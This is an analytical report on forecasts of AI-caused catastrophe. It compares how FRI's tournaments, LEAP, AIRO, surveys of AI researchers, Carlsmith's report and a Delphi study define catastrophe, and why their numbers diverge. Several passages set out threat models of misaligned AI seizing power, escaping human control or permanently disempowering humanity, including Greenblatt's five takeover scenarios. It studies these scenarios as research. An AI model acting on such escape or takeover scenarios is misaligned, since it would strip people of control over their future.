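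The survey answers deserve less trust than the forecasts for existential catastrophe, which people revised over eight weeks. Each participant had to give 16 numbers, some about events eight centuries away. Elsewhere in the study, FRI found that the time people spent could change their answers a lot. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant treated a series of growing AI disasters by 2030 as a strong sign of greater danger. After about an hour's thought, the median participant treated it as mildly reassuring.

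Some answers are also missing. One person in each group apparently skipped the item on AI that causes extinction intentionally, where the disagreement is widest. FRI threw out one sceptic's answers to the four items on well-being because it corrected a wording mistake after that person had replied. Five sceptics and two concerned participants gave no usable figure for "something else".

The sceptics' medians for the 11 futures add up to 78% and the concerned group's to 91.5%, although each person's answers should add up to 100%. The finer comparisons above, such as the 6% and 14% for misery, are therefore only rough.

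The concerned group's figures also clash across questions. They gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. Such a disaster would almost always cause extinction or push the population below half its 2023 level. Yet their medians for the four survey items covering those outcomes add up to only 20.5%. The mismatch may arise because medians need not add up, or because people answered differently on different days. If the gap between the two groups changes by ten points from one question to the next, these inconsistencies may explain part of the change. The fall in the ratio from 167 to 4.6 is far too large for them to explain.

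## Which bad outcomes do the death-toll criteria leave out?

The XPT's two main questions about AI depend on how many people die, and FRI's 2023 definition of existential catastrophe adds only permanent collapses of population or output. If AI systems took control of the world in 2060 and let everyone live in comfort, that outcome would meet none of these criteria. Many researchers would still call this outcome, usually known as disempowerment, an existential catastrophe because humans would have lost control over their future. Researchers also use "existential" for a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow and for other lasting losses of humanity's potential.

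### Extinction and lost potential

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues against defining existential catastrophe as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Even premature extinction might be a small loss if equally intelligent and sentient successors took our place. And some futures without extinction seem about as bad as extinction. Greaves's examples are a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to rule the world forever, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

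Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, covers such cases, and so does a similar one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Greaves asks what "potential" means. If it means the best future still possible, the definition misses a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling, because a wonderful future remains possible.

Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, the average of how good the possible futures are, weighted by their probabilities. An event is an existential catastrophe if

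E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinct now)]

Here E is the expected value of the future, and α is a large fraction such as 90%, though Greaves thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose immediate extinction is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 100, and humanity's current prospects are worth 60. A dictatorship then takes over. It has a 99% chance of lasting, which would make the future worth 2, and a 1% chance of falling, which would restore the old prospects. The future is now worth 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60, or about 2.6. Humanity has lost about 96% of its expected value, so the takeover counts as a catastrophe even though a future worth 100 is still possible.

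This definition captures what people fear, but nobody could use it to settle a forecasting question. In one of Greaves's examples, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Greaves uses the case to argue that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when people discover the truth. The case is also a problem for question writers, because an honest judge with only the public's evidence would wrongly conclude that no catastrophe had happened.

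A definition can avoid the language of value by describing the most important cases instead, as FRI's 2023 definition does. Greaves points out that this usually narrows the definition, and that the choice of cases depends on the writer's own beliefs about what is likely and what is bad. The description may leave out most of what worries someone with other beliefs.

### Greenblatt's objection

After *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) announced the 2023 study's findings, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that FRI's definition probably covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe Greenblatt expected from AI takeover. Greenblatt saw no reason why a typical takeover would collapse the economy or reduce the population below a million. Greenblatt expected the economy to grow enormously and whoever was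 in power to keep some humans around. Even a billionth of the AIs' resources might support a very large human population.

Greenblatt described five takeovers that would not meet FRI's definition. The table also applies the XPT's two thresholds to them.

| What happens | XPT catastrophe: more than 10% dead in five years | XPT extinction: fewer than 5,000 alive | FRI's 2023 existential catastrophe |
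|---|---|---|---|
| AIs seize power by force and kill billions, and the survivors keep a tiny share of resources | Yes | No | No |
| AIs gain control of a powerful country and slowly extend their influence, without mass killing | No | No | No |
| AIs win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up with most of the world's wealth and power | No | No | No |
| AIs escape human control and keep people alive for purposes those people never agreed to | No | No | No |
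| AIs kill all but a few hundred thousand people, then later restore humanity and give it moderate resources | Yes | No | No |

Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad AI takeovers without killing are, since everyone alive could live a full life. Greenblatt counts them as existential catastrophes because AIs that don't represent human interests end up with most of the resources in the universe. This is the lost-potential view, which a forecaster who cares mainly about people living now may not share. Greenblatt added that bad outcomes without a takeover, such as a permanent totalitarian regime, probably wouldn't cause economic collapse or leave a tiny population either.

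Greenblatt's later estimates suggest that the XPT's extinction threshold would miss more AI takeovers than its catastrophe threshold. Given a takeover, Greenblatt expected about half of the people then alive to die, on average, and put the chance of literal extinction within 300 years at about 25%. For the average to reach half, at least 44% of takeovers would have to kill more than a tenth of humanity, because the rest would kill at most a tenth each. If the deaths came within five years, the XPT's catastrophe question would therefore cover at least 44% of takeovers. The extinction question would cover roughly 25% at most.

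The most worried participant in FRI's study moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, ending at 55% for existential catastrophe and about 10% for a takeover that people survive. FRI's definition therefore covered about 85% of that person's total, compared with 25% of Greenblatt's. Greenblatt's fraction can't hold for everyone in the concerned group, since it would imply a total of 220% for this participant. Greenblatt also noticed that the concerned group seemed to disagree, because its median forecast for the deaths of more than 60% of humanity was 32%.

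### Why FRI settled for a narrower definition

Josh Rosenberg, writing as Jhrosenberg, replied that FRI had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. The team interviewed experts but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and had even more trouble defining the destruction of humanity's potential. Its concerned advisers thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the risk. Rosenberg said the forecasts suggested FRI's definition had captured much of what worried the concerned participants, but that FRI wanted better wording for future projects.

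That answers the suspicion that FRI chose a definition to make the worried side look less worried. But the advisers could only vouch that the definition covered their own side's fears. It seems to have left out most of what the sceptics thought might go wrong, since they gave extinction less than 1% of the probability they assigned to the study's six bad outcomes by 2100.

Greenblatt then suggested defining a takeover by whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Rosenberg liked the direction and thought the definition should focus on AI control of resources and power. Greenblatt added that it should exclude successors that people had deliberately chosen, unless those people would later have regretted the choice. Greenblatt also found it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complex.

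Both halves of this test depend on things that may never happen. AIs that could kill everyone might never try, and the people who handed over power might die before anyone learned whether they would have regretted it. That makes the test hard to apply, but FRI had already left a panel of researchers to decide what AI had caused. A panel could rule on takeovers too, if the AIs in charge left it free to do so. FRI can't score forecasts for 2100 in time anyway, so a question that is hard to settle would do little harm.

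Some outcomes that death-toll criteria leave out are easier to count than others, such as the spread of authoritarian government. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, reports forecasts from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly. The experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia were in that class at the time, and the median expert expected the count to stay about the same. If AI progressed rapidly by 2030, the median expert saw a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

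Such a question can be settled by looking up an index, but it measures something milder than the outcome people fear. A dictatorship is an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, and no index can show permanence. A country can become authoritarian in 2035 and hold free elections again in 2050. FRI came closer to the concept of existential catastrophe with a 2026 question on disempowerment, which it put to AI models.

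### Forecasts that used wider wording

Other researchers have accepted vaguer questions in exchange for wider ones. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person who got this part of the survey saw one of three versions:

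- When the cause was "future AI advances", the median of 1,321 answers was 5%.
- When it was humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median of 661 answers was 10%.
- When it was future AI advances within the next 100 years, the median of 655 answers was 5%.

Failing to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances in general. The smaller 2022 survey had produced the same two medians for the same questions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to who happened to answer. Naming a specific danger apparently led people to give higher estimates.

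The XPT's AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a median of 3%, and the AI authors gave 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. The two-point difference says very little about the added risk of disempowerment, because a change of wording that should have lowered the answer raised it by five points. The respondents also differ. The XPT's experts came largely from circles that study existential risk, and only 15% of the AI authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If AI authors in general are less worried than the XPT's experts, their figure for extinction alone might be 1%, and disempowerment would then account for most of the 5%. The survey's results can't separate the two outcomes because a single question covered both. The question also didn't define "severe disempowerment", so one respondent might include a world in which AIs govern by carrying out human wishes, and another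 might exclude it.

Death-toll criteria leave out the harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, though few people would call it existential. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the way these questions were framed and described the complaint that attention to speculative disasters distracts from this existing harm. Many AI authors also worry about outcomes without mass death. When Grace and colleagues asked them about eleven scenarios for the next 30 years, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

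Samotsvety (2022) gave a much higher probability, 25%, to a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. That figure combines the answers of 11 people, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the odds of the rest, so the 25% isn't a median like the XPT's. Among the five who hadn't been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining the group, the figure was 14%.

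Samotsvety's 25% forecast for an AI takeover assumes that no other catastrophe comes first, but dropping that assumption would change little. A 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe would lower the forecast to 22.5%. The chance would have to be above 90% to lower it to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. Some of the remaining difference must come from takeovers that kill few people, but Samotsvety didn't say how many people it expected a takeover to kill.

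Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI offers a better comparison, because superforecasters later answered its questions. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid Good Judgment Inc., a company that employs superforecasters, $231,000 for the review. The questions were deliberately loose. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy's form for reviewers, called some of the claims "imprecisely operationalized" and requested only rough probabilities. The table gives Carlsmith's original figures and the superforecasters' from May 2023. Each condition assumes that the ones above it hold, and the deadline is 2070.

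| Condition | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that plans and has strategic awareness | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
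| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, as reported | 5% | 1% |

(The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2% and not 1%, since a group's typical answers needn't multiply to its typical total. Carlsmith's own estimate was not steady either. In a footnote to the report, he wrote that it moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.)

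No condition in this chain sets a minimum number of deaths, yet the superforecasters' total probability and Carlsmith's still differ fivefold. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous AI would be possible, attractive to build and hard to align. The gap comes from the later steps, most of all disempowerment, which Carlsmith thought eight times as likely once misaligned systems had done great damage.

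Carlsmith was almost certain that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but the superforecasters thought it more likely that it wouldn't be. A question about disempowerment itself would drop this last condition and shrink the ratio between the two forecasts by a factor of about 2.4, from five to about two on the reported totals. That part of the difference comes from disagreement about what counts as a catastrophe rather than about what will happen.

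### Whose forecasts does the omission lower more?

Leaving out disempowerment probably lowers the concerned group's forecasts by more percentage points than the sceptics'. The typical concerned participant in the 2023 study expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future by 2045, which implies a probability above 50% by 2100, but gave an existential catastrophe only a 20% chance. At least 30 points must therefore belong to futures in which AI runs the world but FRI's definition isn't met. FRI didn't ask how many of those futures would be bad, but if even a third of the 30 points were, the group's forecast would rise by ten points. The sceptics' median date was 2450, which suggests they thought an AI takeover this century was much less likely.

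In relative terms, the effect is probably the reverse, because the sceptics start so close to zero. Adding one percentage point for disempowerment would make their 0.12% more than nine times as high, but would raise the concerned group's 20% by a twentieth. The sceptics also had in mind bad futures that FRI's main question left out, above all those in which AI makes life miserable. Rosenberg and colleagues report that some sceptics expected AI to cause a collapse of civilisation from which humanity would recover, and others expected humans and AI to merge gradually in a way that fitted none of the questions.

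Two sets of superforecasts also hint that widening the definition beyond deaths has a large effect. In FRI's summary of the XPT, superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of AI extinction by 2100 when they assumed that powerful AI would exist by 2070, which would take the closing survey's median of 0.225% to about 1%. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters made the same assumption about artificial general intelligence and gave a 6% chance that it would cause extinction or permanently curtail humanity's potential by 2200. That is about six times as high. Some of the increase must come from the extra century, and some may come from the arrival of GPT-4 or from the different forecasters.

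As a rough illustration, suppose the wider wording multiplied the superforecasters' 0.38% extinction forecast in the XPT by six and the experts' 3% by Greenblatt's four. The forecasts would rise to about 2.3% and 12%. The ratio between them would fall from 7.9 to about 5, but the gap would grow from 2.6 percentage points to almost ten. Both multipliers are probably too high for the groups as a whole. Smaller ones would still widen the gap in points, but the ratio would rise or fall depending on which group's multiplier was larger.

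A better estimate would require asking the same people about both takeover and deaths. A study could ask AI experts and superforecasters for three probabilities: that an AI takeover happens by 2100, that at least 90% of people would survive it, and that a takeover with that many survivors would still be a disaster. Multiplying the three would give each person's probability of a takeover disaster that the XPT's thresholds leave out, without comparing one group's median with another's.

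Before forecasting, both groups should also decide which of Greenblatt's five takeovers count as existential catastrophes. If they agreed, any difference in their forecasts of takeover would come from different expectations rather than different definitions. They might not agree, since Carlsmith gave 95% and the superforecasters 40% for the same condition.

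## What have later studies found with other thresholds and other panels?

In 2026, FRI used the XPT's 10% threshold again, first with a new panel of experts and then with four AI models. The experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5%, less than half the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. The models' median was 12.3%. When FRI asked about a far smaller disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, superforecasters gave it a higher probability than experts did. A separate study, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic. Its 272 experts gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of doing that much harm by 2030.

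### The 10% threshold in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered its ninth survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports median expert forecasts of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

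The experts also answered under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe (more than 10% dead) | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
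| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes the difference between the two worlds as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelvefold, though the higher figure is only 1%. In their written arguments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about the threshold. Some expected smaller AI disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so they could expect a lot of harm from AI and still forecast a low probability on this question.

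The median expert gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. FRI also calculated the share of total risk that each person attributed to AI and took the median of those shares, which avoids the problem with dividing one group median by another. The median share among experts was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while those who gave low shares regarded war and pandemics as large risks in their own right.

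The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed superforecasters, but its public summary omits their figures at the 10% threshold, so it doesn't show whether the 2022 gap between them and the experts still exists. If the superforecasters' median for 2100 were still 2.13%, the experts' 5% would be 2.3 times as high, compared with 5.6 times in 2022, and the narrowing would be due entirely to the experts' lower median. In LEAP's first three surveys, which covered AI's abilities and uses rather than disasters, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

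### Why the experts' figure is lower than in 2022

Both surveys used the same death toll, five-year window and three dates. The next table compares the answers and includes the forecasts that FRI collected from AI models in September 2026.

| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
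| By 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5% | 12.3% |

LEAP's wording differs from the XPT's in two small ways. LEAP counts deaths only among people alive at the start of the five-year window, so a baby who is born and dies within it doesn't count. This can hardly have changed anyone's forecast. The rule about causes could matter more. The XPT's rule covered deaths that wouldn't have happened "but for" AI's involvement in the year before, while FRI's summary of the LEAP question refers to catastrophes "directly caused by AI". A panellist who read "directly" strictly would exclude a nuclear war that began with a false alarm from an AI system, which the XPT's rule included.

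The LEAP experts' other answers limit how much this can explain. Even if they had attributed every catastrophe they expected to AI, from natural pandemics to asteroids, their median would have been 10%, still below the 12% of 2022. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress are not enough on their own either, because the experts' median was also 10% when they assumed rapid progress. Their median would have passed the 2022 figure, at 15%, only if they had both assumed rapid progress and attributed every catastrophe to AI.

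That leaves the panel. The XPT's AI experts were about 30 volunteers, many of them from circles that study existential risk. LEAP began with lists of people whom policymakers might consult. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe four groups:

- Computer scientists, chosen because other researchers cite them heavily or because their papers got top ratings at the leading AI conferences.
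- Economists, including those who study AI and people who attend economics conferences about it.
- Staff of AI companies, especially people who had contributed to leading models.
- Researchers at institutions that work on AI policy.

FRI also invited the people on *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and let participants recommend others. The panel had 339 experts in November 2025. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on FRI's extended lists had joined, so LEAP also has a selection problem. FRI gives more weight to answers from groups that are under-represented among those who replied, but it can do this only for traits it knows about everyone on the lists, and these don't include how worried people are about AI. But LEAP invited people to forecast things like electricity use, drug discovery and AI companionship, so someone who finds talk of extinction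 silly had less reason to decline than with the XPT.

The mix of professions probably doesn't explain the lower figure. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four groups in the first three surveys, though none of those surveys asked about catastrophes.

The two panels also worked differently. The XPT's experts argued with one another for months, while the median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90. LEAP pays people partly for accuracy, though this can't apply to forecasts for 2100. FRI writes detailed resolution criteria for LEAP and shows them to the panellists, but some still misunderstand the questions. It had to drop one about the use of AI in school lessons because so many people had misread it.

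The more broadly recruited panel gave lower figures than the XPT's experts by a factor of 2.4, as we would expect if those experts were unusually worried. This fits the earlier guess that recruitment and measurement together account for a factor of two or three in the extinction forecasts. The effect of changing the panel may be larger, because AI advanced faster after 2022 than either XPT group had expected, which should have raised everyone's estimates.

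The forecasts for 2030 are almost the same, 0.35% from the XPT's experts and 0.3% from LEAP's, but the XPT's covered about eight years and LEAP's about four and a half. Averaged over those periods, the risk is 0.04 percentage points a year in the 2022 forecast and 0.07 in the 2026 one. The newer panel therefore sees more risk per year up to 2030 than the older one did, but much less between 2030 and 2100, at 4.7 percentage points against 11.65.

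Only repeated answers from the same people can show whether forecasts differ because the panel changed or because people changed their minds. LEAP should eventually provide these answers, because FRI plans to repeat earlier questions from the panel's second year onwards.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

LEAP's ninth survey also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, higher than the 62% given by the median expert and the 35% given by the median member of the public.

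The difference is eight points, or a ratio of 1.1, and it may be due to chance, since FRI's summary doesn't give the spread of the answers. It is still much smaller than in the XPT, where the experts' median for a catastrophe by 2050 was almost seven times the superforecasters'. The ratio between the groups' nuclear forecasts in the XPT was also larger for worse outcomes, and LEAP suggests the same pattern for AI.

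Superforecasters gave 70% here, which makes it less likely that the 2022 gap arose because they avoided high probabilities or thought AI was mostly hype. They seem to expect AI to do serious harm, but they doubt, or at least doubted in 2022, that it would kill a tenth of humanity.

Both groups also agreed about timing. If such an event happens at all, they saw a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying that 25% by the experts' 62% gives them about a 15.5% chance of an event by 2031, and the superforecasters' figure is 17.5%. The forecasters thought the most likely sources were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

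A single airliner crash caused by a faulty AI system could meet the 50-death condition. The superforecasters' training in base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, should help with an event of that size, but there is no base rate for AI killing a tenth of humanity.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. It uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. FRI publishes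 the median of the four forecasts.

On 10 September, the medians for a catastrophe in which at least 10% of people die and AI is the proximate cause were 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, they were 0.04%, 1.1%, 8.5% and 19%. The models' forecasts varied about as much as people's do. For AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5's forecast was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%.

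AIRO's figures are higher than the LEAP experts' at every date and close to those of the XPT's AI experts. The similarity to the XPT may be a coincidence, or the models may be partly repeating human forecasts, since they can read FRI's reports while they do their research.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, the same question Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers. The question had no deadline, and the models had no access to the web. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that their estimates are probably not independent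 judgments. The estimates rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

Kauk's 10% and AIRO's 12.3% are not directly comparable because the two questions cover different futures. Only AIRO's catastrophe question counts a plague that kills a billion people in 2060, and only Kauk's counts a peaceful, permanent AI takeover in 2150.

FRI argues for listening to the models because of their record on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's forecasting test. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He adds that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones, starting with forecasts of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" In a summer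 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

AIRO's questions about catastrophe are very unlike traditional forecasting questions. A good record of forecasting next month's events is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100, for AI models as much as for people.

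AIRO also collects conditional forecasts from the models. On 10 September, the models forecast that the leading score on the capabilities index would be 176 six months later. If progress instead matched the 75th percentile of a model's own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Besides the 10% question, AIRO has questions about smaller harms, at several thresholds, from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. Each threshold can be met by a number of deaths or by an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. FRI warns that these are not forecasts of deaths alone. They also count cumulative harm, so many small incidents can together reach a threshold, whereas LEAP's question about 50 deaths required a single event to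 do all the damage.

Another AIRO question is about "AI-enabled human disempowerment", which the XPT's criteria left out. The launch announcement mentions the question but doesn't include its definition or a forecast. Experts have struggled to define disempowerment, so the definition would be at least as interesting as the forecast.

### A million deaths, $100 billion, or the end of privacy

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. Each person rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34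 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The top level was "catastrophic", and an outcome could reach it in any of ten areas of harm. These are some of the conditions:

- More than a million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity.
- At least $100 billion in direct financial loss.
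- Infrastructure collapse across several countries.
- Global democratic collapse or a lasting authoritarian regime.
- A total surveillance state or a worldwide loss of privacy.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching this level by 2030, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were. For the five risks they rated most severe on average, the chances were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power, 16.6% for competition between AI developers and 12.8% for false information. It is hard to see false information killing a million people within five years, so the experts who worried about it were probably thinking of other conditions on the list, such as a global breakdown of truth and trust.

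Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts' estimates fell for every risk, but all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%.

These probabilities can't be added up because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon falls under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues also warn that they didn't ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 risks would become catastrophic.

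All three of the smaller thresholds offer a choice between deaths and money, but the exchange rates are very different.

| Question | Deaths | Damage | Damage that counts as much as one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| One of AIRO's levels | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

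The ratio between the death and damage thresholds affects which kind of disaster a forecast is mostly about. In LEAP's question, 50 deaths are far easier to reach than $100 billion of damage. In the Delphi study, the damage threshold is easier to reach, because a cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, while a million deaths would take something like a major war or pandemic.

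Saeri and colleagues first set the financial condition at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion because estimates suggested that some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage every year. Losses from ordinary crime may reach even the higher figure. The FBI recorded almost $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Under slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If the missing years are filled in evenly, the losses from 2026 to 2030 total about $170 billion, counting only reports to one country's police. If AI were behind 60% of those losses, a Delphi expert who added up the years could have called the total catastrophic. The scale describes that level as "economic collapse", which suggests something far worse, so each expert had to decide whether to follow the wording or the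 number.

### How much the threshold could explain

The Delphi study's estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone is 21.5%, about 72 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for all AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues attribute the low probabilities in forecasting tournaments to a stricter definition of catastrophe, which requires 800 million deaths instead of one million. LEAP's answers allow a rough check of this explanation, because the same panel answered questions about two very different death tolls.

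Suppose the chance of at least N deaths falls as a power of N, a common assumption about the sizes of disasters:

P(N) = c × N^(−k)

The LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of about 15.5% for the smaller event by 2031 (N = 50) and 0.3% for the larger one by 2030 (N = 800 million). Treating the two dates as one makes little difference. Fitting the formula to these two points gives k ≈ 0.24. For a million deaths, the formula then gives about 1.5%, five times the figure for 800 million. If anything, 1.5% is too high, because some of the 15.5% must come from events that do $100 billion of damage but kill few people.

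On this estimate, lowering the death toll explains a factor of about 5 in the 72-fold difference. Some of the rest arises because FRI reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. On the question that Kauk borrowed from Grace and colleagues, the AI researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, a factor of 3.2. If the same factor applied to the Delphi study, the death toll and the averaging together would explain a factor of about 16, leaving a factor of about 4.5 unexplained.

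Several things could make up the remaining 4.5:

- **Money and intangible harm.** Experts could reach the catastrophic level through financial loss, political collapse or the loss of privacy, none of which the 10% question counts.
- **The answer format.** Someone who spread 100 points evenly over five levels would have put 20 on catastrophe, close to the figures for the top risks. An expert who thought the true chance was one in a thousand would have had to give it a tenth of a point.
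- **The panel.** The experts were AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and each rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than AI experts in general.

The definition may explain much more than the death toll suggests, because LEAP's smaller event shares the Delphi study's $100 billion condition. If that condition produced most of the LEAP experts' 15.5%, the definition could explain a factor of about 50 out of 72. A factor of 50 is surely too high, because 50 deaths are much easier to reach than $100 billion. The definition therefore accounts for a factor of between 5 and 50, probably nearer the middle of that range once intangible harms are included.

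Saeri and colleagues compare their results with a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They describe the two as broadly consistent, within an order of magnitude. That is a loose test, because the XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by less than a factor of ten in their forecasts of extinction by 2100.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public version of the study, points out that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Whether that applies here depends on which catastrophe the experts meant. Most people would want much stronger action against a 10% chance of a million deaths than against a 10% chance of $100 billion in fraud losses over five years, and the study's probabilities don't distinguish between the two outcomes.

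## What do the groups disagree about when the criteria are the same?

The sceptics and the concerned participants in FRI's 2023 study used the same definition, but the sceptics' median forecast ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at most kinds of thinking by 2100. They disagreed about how soon it would take charge, whether it would have any reason to harm people, whether it could kill everyone, and whether society would stop it in time. They also disagreed about how much to trust a long theoretical argument about something that has never happened.

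*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the working paper on the XPT, called the failure of either side to move after hearing the other's estimates the most pressing practical question to explain. Misunderstanding does not explain it well. In a closing survey for their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists people wrote for their opponents closely matched the ones the opponents wrote for themselves. One difference was that the sceptics were much more likely to name caution as a good argument for concern, because even an unlikely disaster deserves preparation if it is bad enough. That argument supports preparing for a disaster but does not make the disaster more probable.

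### How soon AI would far exceed humans

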